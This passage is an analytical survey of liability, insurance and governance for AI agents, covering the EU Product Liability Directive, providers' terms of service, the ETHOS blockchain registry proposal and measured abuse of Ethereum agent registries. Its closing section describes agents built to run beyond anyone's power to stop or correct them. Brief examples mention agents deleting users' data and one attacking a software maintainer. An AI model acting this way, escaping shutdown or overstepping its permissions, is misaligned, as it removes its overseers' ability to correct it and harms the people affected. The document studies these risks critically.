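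Liability under the directive is strict. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A developer remains liable for defects that come from later updates under its control.

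Suppose a woman buys an agent to organise her computer, it deletes twenty years of family photographs, and a specialist charges her €1,200 to recover them. She has little idea what went wrong. The directive helps her in three ways:

- Disclosure: if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to produce relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
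- Presumed defect: if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must do the same if the agent broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Complex cases: if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

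The developer can rebut each presumption, but it now has a strong reason to keep good logs, because missing evidence will tend to count against it.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so Moffatt, Mobley and the van buyer could not claim compensation under it. It applies mainly to manufacturers. A deployer is generally liable only if it sells the product as its own or substantially modifies it, so a lender that used a sound agent badly would not be liable under this directive.

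In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining cases. It would have helped people who sued over someone's fault, including a deployer's, by allowing courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer discrimination or financial loss therefore still depend on national law, which often requires them to prove what happened inside someone else's software.

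### Terms of service

Developers try to settle liability in advance through their terms of service. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compares 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. All nine generally let users own or keep rights in their content while making them responsible for checking it and for what follows from its use. Some examples:

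| Provider | What its terms provide |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate |
| Anthropic | Use of the service and its actions is at the user's own risk, and total liability is capped at the amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| GitHub | Users must ensure that Copilot's suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
| Cursor | Users must cover claims arising from unauthorised use, legal violations or content they submit |
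| Replit | Users must cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use |

Treude finds that the terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of its user's intent, however much the agent did alone. This was reasonable when a tool suggested a line of code and a programmer decided whether to keep it. It is less reasonable when an agent changes forty files overnight, because the user is responsible for checking more work but is no better able to check it. Treude studied mostly published terms, and large customers can negotiate better ones. OpenAI, for example, protects some business customers against claims over its output, unless they ignored its safety features.

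Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, largely defends this arrangement. He argues that people are free to refuse a service, so those who accept it and act on it are responsible. He holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent, but says a user who accepts the terms becomes responsible for using it safely, apart from serious bugs. The freedom to refuse gives little protection to people who click "agree" without reading, as Burgess acknowledges many do, and none to the van buyer, who never chose the lender's agent.

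An agent developer's terms would mostly fail against third parties, because a contract generally can't remove the rights of someone who did not agree to it. Suppose a freelance designer tells a coding agent to tidy up a client's online shop, and it deletes the order records, which costs the client £50,000. The client can sue the designer for breach of contract. It can also sue the developer for negligence, even though the designer accepted the developer's terms, but it would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and was careless.

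If the client wins and a court orders the developer to pay the £50,000, the developer may be able to recover it from the designer under an indemnity in the terms. If she has only £5,000, the developer bears the other £45,000. An indemnity therefore shifts only as much of the loss as the user can pay, which is not much for a freelancer.

Even users are not always bound by a developer's terms. Bot Mutiny notes a ruling that xAI could not use its terms to force a customer into arbitration because the notice on its sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. EU and British law also restrict unfair terms in consumer contracts, and the new Product Liability Directive forbids developers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability under it.

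### Strict liability or fault

Lawmakers could make deployers strictly liable for their agents, so that a lender paid for every wrongful refusal even if it had been careful. Under a fault-based rule, the lender would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. In an invented example, a lender's agent handles 10,000 applications a year, and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant £500. The lender has three options:

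| Precaution | Yearly cost | Wrongful refusals | Loss to applicants | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 200 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Software that detects unreadable pages | £20,000 | 80 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| The same software, plus an employee who checks refusals | £50,000 | 40 | £20,000 | £70,000 |

The software is the best choice overall because it gives the lowest total cost. Under strict liability, the lender bears that whole cost, so it buys the software. Under a fault rule, a well-informed court would find the lender careless only if it had not bought the software. The lender must then choose between paying £100,000 in compensation and £20,000 for the software, so it again buys the software. The rules differ in who pays the remaining £40,000, which falls on the lender under strict liability and on 80 blameless applicants under the fault rule.

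Courts seldom have that much information, which is the best argument for strict liability. If applicants can prove carelessness in only one in ten cases, a lender without the software expects to pay £10,000 in compensation. That is less than the software costs, so under the fault rule the lender doesn't buy it. Under strict liability, applicants don't need to prove carelessness, though they must still discover that their refusals were wrong.

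Strict liability also encourages precautions that no court would think to require. If an engineer invents a £5,000 test that prevents another 30 wrongful refusals, a strictly liable lender will use it, raising its spending on precautions to £25,000, because it saves £15,000 in compensation. A lender under the fault rule already counts as careful, so it has no financial reason to adopt it. The rules can also affect whether the lender uses an agent at all. If the agent saves £45,000 a year in wages compared with staff who make no such mistakes, it is worth using under the fault rule, where it costs the lender £20,000, but not under strict liability, where it costs £60,000 and the lender keeps its staff instead.

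Defenders of fault-based rules can reverse that last result by assuming instead that the staff would have wrongly refused 300 people. Employers normally pay for an employee's mistake only if the employee was at fault, so many of those 300 would get no compensation. A lender that is strictly liable for software but not for people might then keep the staff, even though the agent would have harmed far fewer applicants.

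Strict liability also works badly on companies that can't pay. A lender with only £30,000 would go bankrupt whether or not it bought the £20,000 software, because it would owe at least £40,000 either way. Under the fault rule, buying the software would leave it with £10,000 and no debts. Some proposals therefore combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, including for AI systems with their own legal entity.

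Another objection to strict liability for deployers is that they may be unable to correct the fault. If a developer's model misreads payslips, strict liability gives the lender using it a reason to demand a better one. But a small lender has little bargaining power, and the terms Treude studied suggest many developers would refuse to share the cost. Making the developer liable as well would put pressure on the company that can change the model. Strict liability for deployers seems most justified where an error is easy to verify, such as a false income figure, and the affected person could not have avoided it. It is harder to apply to a hiring decision among several good candidates, because a court would first have to decide what counts as a mistake.

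### What insurers will cover

Most businesses insure against being sued, but their policies were designed for risks other than AI. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, professional indemnity insurance covers bad advice or services, and cyber insurance covers hacking and lost data. Many policies don't mention AI, so a lender may not find out whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

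Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly, which removes doubt about whether a policy covers it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for the industry. W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion in some professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. These exclusions are optional, so two lenders using the same AI agent may have very different protection.

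Insurers worry most that many claims could arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a £1 million loss in a given year. On average it will pay £10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than about £20 million. If all the deployers use the same model and any loss would come from a single fault that affects them all, the average is still £10 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing £1 billion. The second case is a serious possibility because a few companies supply most of the leading models.

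The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. Such insurers have to test a system before setting a price, which gives the deployer a reason to fix faults and keep records. But cover for underperformance may not pay for errors within the expected rate. If a lender's agent was right 98 per cent of the time when the insurer tested it and still is, it has performed as expected, and the lender may itself have to compensate people harmed by the other 2 per cent of decisions.

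## A decentralised public registry of agents

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), a worldwide public registry that would identify AI agents, sort them by risk, monitor them, penalise bad conduct and settle disputes. No government or company would own the registry. It would run on a blockchain, or shared ledger, and the people with an interest in its rules would vote on them. Insurers that test agents before covering them do some of a regulator's work, but only for deployers who choose to buy a policy. ETHOS would make insurance compulsory for all but the least risky agents.

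Chaffer and colleagues accept that a central regulator offers clear accountability, but object that it also concentrates power. Industry may capture the regulator, its officials may work in secret, marginalised people may get no say, and one failure can disable the whole system. Developers can also move to whichever country has the laxest rules.

Robodebt supports part of this case, since the government kept the scheme going despite losing repeatedly at the tribunal. But a royal commission could later question the people who ran it. Thousands of anonymous voters would be much harder to question, so ETHOS may let more people demand an explanation while leaving nobody who has to give one. Two of the five authors also list a decentralised organisation, Gemach DAO, as an affiliation, so they have an interest in the answer.

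### Attributes and tiers

ETHOS assesses each agent on four attributes: autonomy (how independently it decides and acts), decision-making complexity (how intricate its tasks and surroundings are), adaptability (how well it adjusts to new data or circumstances), and impact potential (how far its consequences reach). Chaffer and colleagues illustrate all four with an agent that runs a city's disaster response. It dispatches ambulances without asking, weighs one hospital's needs against another's, changes its plans as the floodwater rises, and affects everyone who lives there.

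They then adapt the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act:

| Tier | Examples | Duties | Insurance and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare agents, mass surveillance, manipulative systems | Complete ban, with severe penalties | None, because the agent is illegal |
| High | Medical diagnosis, judicial AI, financial management | Strict oversight, frequent audits, continuous monitoring | Registration as a legal entity and compulsory insurance |
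| Moderate | Workplace tools, education, customer service | Disclosure to users, privacy compliance, bias checks, periodic audits | Compulsory insurance, with the operator accountable |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices, recreational AI | Self-certification and basic compliance | Optional insurance, with the operator generally liable |

The attributes don't match the tiers well. Chaffer and colleagues call the attributes measurable, but they give no scale, weights or formula for turning them into a tier. They mostly sort their examples into tiers by purpose. A personal assistant that works for days unsupervised and edits its own instructions would score high on autonomy and adaptability, yet personal assistants are in the lowest tier.

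The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer might well have been placed in a lower ETHOS tier, where its deployer, who barely supervised it, would have certified it. ETHOS could move the agent to a higher tier after the attack, but only if the deployer had registered it and somebody reported what it did.

### One medical agent in the registry

For example, an agent that reads chest X-rays and patients' notes at a rural clinic and recommends treatment for tuberculosis belongs in the high tier. When its developer registers it, the agent receives a self-sovereign identity, a digital identity that only authorised people can read. The identity holds an identification number valid in every country, the agent's tier, its performance records and its audit results.

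Auditors then test the agent for bias and privacy problems. If it passes, they issue soulbound tokens, certificates on the blockchain that nobody can transfer. A company that doesn't want to show the auditors its code can instead give them a zero-knowledge proof, which verifies a claim about the code without revealing it.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) must approve high-risk agents. A DAO is a group that makes decisions by voting through software on a blockchain. This DAO's members could include governments, developers, auditors, ethicists and ordinary users, and doctors' votes might count for more on medical agents.

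Once approved, the agent works inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. The environment produces a record of each action for the ledger. The ledger also needs data on whether the diagnoses were right. The sealed processor can't provide this, so oracles, services that carry outside data onto a blockchain, add the clinic's results.

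Validators check the data the oracles send. Each validator stakes tokens, a deposit it can lose for approving false data, and earns a reward for accurate work. A majority of validators must approve the data before it enters the registry.

A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that acts automatically when set conditions are met, can carry out the last step without an official. If the standard for this kind of agent allows it to miss 10 per cent of tuberculosis cases and the approved data show that it misses 15 per cent, the contract can revoke its certificate, fine the company or freeze the agent. It can also refer the matter to a human.

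A patient whom the agent wrongly cleared could file a dispute on the platform. Verifiers with good reputations would check the ledger for what the agent received and recommended. Chaffer and colleagues call their approach decentralised justice, and describe digital courts that pay jurors recruited from the public to decide cases. A smart contract would then carry out the decision, for example by paying compensation or changing how the agent works.

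### False data on a permanent ledger

In this example the clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have tuberculosis. The agent flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. The clinic can't afford a laboratory test for every patient, so it tests only those the agent flagged. The other ten patients with tuberculosis go home untested, and the clinic's records show 40 cases found and none missed.

The true miss rate is 20 per cent, twice what the standard allows, but the oracle reports zero. Extra oracles won't help if they all draw on the clinic's records. The validators compare timestamps and sources, find that everything agrees, and approve the figure. After that, the ledger prevents anyone from correcting the figure or tampering with it, although someone could add a later entry that contradicts it.

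Chaffer and colleagues expect an unalterable record to eliminate disputes over the facts. It could do so for facts about the software, such as which X-ray the agent read, but for facts about the world it only preserves what somebody entered. The ledger would also permanently record the van buyer's £1,400. To find the missed cases, the clinic would still need a nurse and a budget to test some of the 900 patients the agent cleared. A random sample of 200 would include about two people with tuberculosis, which would suggest that the agent had missed roughly nine or ten in total.

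The ledger also seems plainly incompatible with the GDPR, although Chaffer and colleagues present ETHOS as a complement to it. ETHOS would store the raw data behind each decision, such as medical records in their example, in permanent blocks. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but nobody can erase a permanent block.

The clinic could keep the X-ray on its own computer and put only the file's hash on the ledger, so that it can delete the X-ray on request. But the hash is useless as evidence without the file, so a patient who asked for erasure could destroy the proof she needed for a claim. The hash may also count as personal data if somebody can link it to her.

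### What it costs to bribe a validator

The company has a lot to lose if the registry freezes its agent, so it might bribe validators to approve false results. Suppose a validator has staked 100 tokens, has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, and keeps the bribe either way. Her expected loss from cheating is 0.3 × 100 = 30 tokens, so a bribe of 40 tokens leaves her 10 tokens better off on average.

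To deter that 40-token bribe, the stake would have to exceed about 133 tokens (40 ÷ 0.3), or the chance of catching her would have to exceed 40 per cent. Under ETHOS, a dishonest validator can also face a temporary ban and a loss of reputation. If getting caught would cost her a further 50 tokens in future earnings, her expected loss is 0.3 × 150 = 45 tokens, so she should refuse 40, but the company can then offer 50.

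A larger stake also discourages people from volunteering as validators, because one honest mistake could cost them a fortune. The deposit is in the registry's own tokens, so it deters half as much if their price halves, whereas the company can pay its bribes in dollars.

Requiring majority approval makes bribery more expensive, because the company has to bribe 11 of the 21 validators. But once it has done so, the false report passes and the ten honest validators appear to be wrong. The bribed majority's chance of being caught then falls well below 30 per cent unless someone outside the group checks the clinic's figures. ETHOS includes audits, but their effectiveness here depends on whether the auditors gather their own evidence or only read the ledger.

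### Who holds the votes

A company could also try to win the vote that approves its agent. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on power in existing DAOs, most of which give one vote to each token. Cong and colleagues studied 342 DAOs and found that voters who each held more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Turnout averaged about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent at ordinary corporations. A separate study of 872 DAOs found that insiders such as founders and developers had enough votes, on average, to decide matters alone in 7.54 per cent of them.

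Some people have bought or seized control outright. In 2024, a trader known as Humpy acquired enough of the lending service Compound's tokens to pass a proposal to send some of its reserves to a vault the trader controlled. In 2022, an anonymous attacker took $182 million from the DAO Beanstalk. Balietti and colleagues add that anonymity makes conflicts of interest hard to detect. For example, a medical company could vote for its own agent under several names.

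ETHOS would also weight votes by expertise and reputation, so these figures don't transfer to it directly. But somebody has to decide who counts as a medical expert. If the token holders decide, the largest holders choose the experts. If a national medical council decides, the registry relies on the kind of central institution it was meant to avoid. The second option is probably better, but choosing it means conceding much of the argument for decentralisation.

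*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025), a follow-up by the lead author, acknowledges that voting by tokens can concentrate power among the rich. It proposes capping the tokens any one entity can stake for voting and reducing the weight of votes whose holders stop contributing. The cap works only if the registry can identify which wallets belong to the same owner, and Chaffer leaves that to audits by the validators. If the cap were 5 per cent and the audits missed the connection, a company with eleven wallets could hold 55 per cent of the votes.

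### Penalties without a hearing

His other, more useful revision would let a panel of people review the case and overrule the software when an agent faces a large automatic penalty over a contested decision. The 2024 version allowed smart contracts to refer matters to humans "when necessary" without specifying when that would be.

Suppose a flood brings the clinic hundreds of people with other lung diseases, which make tuberculosis harder to see, and the agent's miss rate rises to 12 per cent. The smart contract freezes the agent overnight. The clinic has no radiologist, so its patients get no readings. A person who heard the clinic's explanation might have let the agent continue, with a warning on each result. In Bovens's terms, the software goes straight from information to judgment, and any debate comes after the penalty.

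Online juries at least allow both sides to speak, but paying jurors is hard to do well. In one common design, jurors deposit tokens and gain if they vote with the majority. This rewards a juror for guessing how the others will vote, which may differ from her own judgment after studying the X-rays.

Chaffer and colleagues describe an agent distributing humanitarian relief that sends supplies to large cities, where delivery is cheap, and neglects small communities that are hard to reach. The ledger could list every delivery, but people would still dispute whether the agent's priorities were fair.

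Enforcement is also weaker than it looks, because a smart contract can pay a patient only from money already placed under its control. It can't take funds from the company's bank account or make the clinic see her again. For either, she would need an ordinary court, which would have to decide whether to respect the online jury's verdict.

### Legal status and compulsory insurance

Chaffer and colleagues also consider giving highly autonomous agents a limited legal status, comparable to a corporation's. Each agent would carry insurance and could be liable for the damage it caused. They don't recommend adopting the idea immediately, and they worry about how it would affect the notion of responsibility.

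Their account of who would pay is inconsistent. They say the new status shifts the burden from developers and operators to the AI system itself, but also that accountability rests with developers and operators first. Suppose the medical agent's error leaves a patient with losses of £3 million, and its legal entity has £200,000 and a £1 million insurance policy. If liability has shifted to the entity, the patient receives £1.2 million and nobody owes her the rest. If the developer and the clinic remain liable, she can pursue them for the other £1.8 million.

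The second arrangement is clearly better for her, and it would preserve the developer's reason to be careful. But it makes the legal entity hard to justify. Compulsory insurance for the developer would provide the same £1 million without a new kind of legal person.

The best argument for legal status is that it gives the patient one defendant. She would not have to find out whether the fault lay with the developer, the clinic or the supplier of the language model. The entity's funds might also survive the developer's bankruptcy, and some agents may have no traceable owner.

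Chaffer and colleagues cite Lior's argument that an AI agent can't assume legal responsibility because it lacks judgment and is only an instrument of the person who oversees it. They reply that agents may one day acquire qualities such as judgment. Neither point seems decisive, because a corporation has no judgment apart from that of its people, yet the law treats it as a person for convenience. But a court can question and disqualify a company's directors, and its shareholders lose money when it pays damages. An AI entity made only of software and a bank balance would have no such people to deter, and its creators could give it very little money and keep the profits.

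Existing law can already provide some accountability for agents. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet that came to hold millions of dollars' worth of tokens. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the assets, with a board of trustees to guide the chatbot's development. Because trustees are people with legal duties, a trust would ensure that humans still had to answer for the chatbot.

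Compulsory insurance has a stronger case by itself. If the medical agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a £1 million claim, the insurer must charge at least £20,000 a year. If better testing would halve the risk, the premium could fall by £10,000, so whoever pays it has a reason to spend up to that much on testing. The incentive works best if the developer pays, because if the clinic pays, the developer has this incentive only when clinics start to choose safer agents.

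Chaffer and colleagues would also let consumers insure their own assistants, for example against a large payment made by mistake. This would protect the user, but it would help other people the assistant harmed only if the policy covered their claims, and insurance is optional in the lowest tier.

Nobody has built ETHOS. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that "the absence of empirical validation leaves questions" about whether it would work, that some of its parts may be incompatible, and that the world may not agree on ethical standards. They also say four tiers may be too crude for agents with mixed uses or for groups of agents. They suggest a pilot in a single industry such as finance. Chaffer calls his later additions "purely theoretical".

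### Ethereum's agent registries

People have built some of the pieces separately. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered entry linking to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry collects feedback from customers, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live in January 2026, though the standard is still officially a draft. It has no risk tiers, compulsory insurance or juries.

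Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification acknowledges that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. It also lets owners transfer their entries, so a buyer could take over a well-reviewed identity and put different software behind it. ETHOS's non-transferable certificates are meant to avoid this problem.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

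| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

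Most of the entries were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of entries had no link to a description. The feedback did not show that anybody had used the agents, since at least 98.7 per cent of it on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The researchers found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their wallets got their first money from the same source. A cryptocurrency exchange that funds many customers' wallets could produce the same pattern, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. However, the largest groups also gave similar scores with the same labels to one agent after another, which looks much more like the work of a program than of genuine reviewers.

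The scores are cheap to manipulate because the registry's summary is a simple average and it accepts almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating *v* moves the average to a target *t* when

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9). Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but an attacker could still shift an average with enough ratings in that range. For example, five ratings of 100 would raise the average of an agent with ten ratings from 85 to 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one such rating.

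An agent that reads these scores before hiring another agent would therefore learn very little. Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting feedback only from reviewers with a verifiable payment or task, replacing the average score with a median or similar statistic, and requiring a deposit that grows with the reviewer's influence. The deposit is similar to staking in ETHOS, where validators would also risk their own funds, so the measurements are not a fair test of ETHOS as a whole. They do show what happens to an open registry when the parts that are easy to build are deployed before the checks.

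Later counts are higher but no more reassuring. In *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), Jin, Wu and colleagues found 386,665 identities and 527,270 pieces of feedback on 26 networks on 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities and 2 per cent of the feedback, while Base had about 10 per cent of the identities and 79 per cent of the feedback. In *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025, since updated), Shen, Zhang and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 networks by 1 September 2026. The studies evidently count differently, since Jin and colleagues report fewer agents on Base in August than Xiong's team did in May. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

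Payments give a rough idea of how much work agents do for one another. Shen and colleagues traced 432,913 payments on Base through one service that uses x402, a payment standard for software. The payments totalled $130,171, with a median of about a tenth of a cent, and fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. Agents may have moved to other services, since Jin and colleagues followed more routes and found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049. Those payments averaged about five cents, so most were for something far more minor than a medical diagnosis.

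*Agent-to-Agent Finance* gives such systems the more modest purpose of making particular claims checkable. A blockchain can show that one wallet paid another on a certain date. That would help a patient prove that the clinic paid for a reading of her X-ray, but she would need other evidence that the reading was wrong.

### Agents that no one can switch off

ETHOS relies on penalties being able to stop an agent. Hu and colleagues studied agents whose creators try to make them impossible to stop. Such an agent runs in a sealed processor on rented computers, holds the only keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, and can pay for its computing as long as its money lasts. The researchers interviewed 13 people who had worked with these agents and analysed ten recorded talks.

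Supporters trust the agents because no human can secretly change them or steal the money. The same protection stops anyone from correcting an agent that has gone wrong. Hu and colleagues report that these agents have no off switch by default, and that adding one gives control back to a human, which defeats the purpose. If an agent causes harm, no one can sue the agent itself, and those who might be blamed include a developer who gave up control, the owners of the computers and the people who hold the agent's tokens.

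Most current agents are less independent than this suggests. One developer told the researchers that agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access", meaning access to outside services such as a hosted language model. Another accepted that their team was legally responsible because it kept the agent running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also points out that an agent that owns a wallet still depends on the people who run its servers. Agents could become less dependent as more of them use downloaded models, which no supplier can withdraw, but they will still need computers that somebody controls.

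Some creators do add an off switch, but harm doesn't always trigger it. On Spore.fun, an experimental platform where agents issue their own tokens and breed new agents, the server stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks, so a fraudulent agent that made its investors rich would keep running.

ETHOS could revoke such an agent's certificates within seconds, but the agent would keep operating until the companies that rent it computers, or the people who do business with it, checked the registry and cut it off. One interviewee warned that even then, it is technically very difficult to prove that nobody will start another copy.
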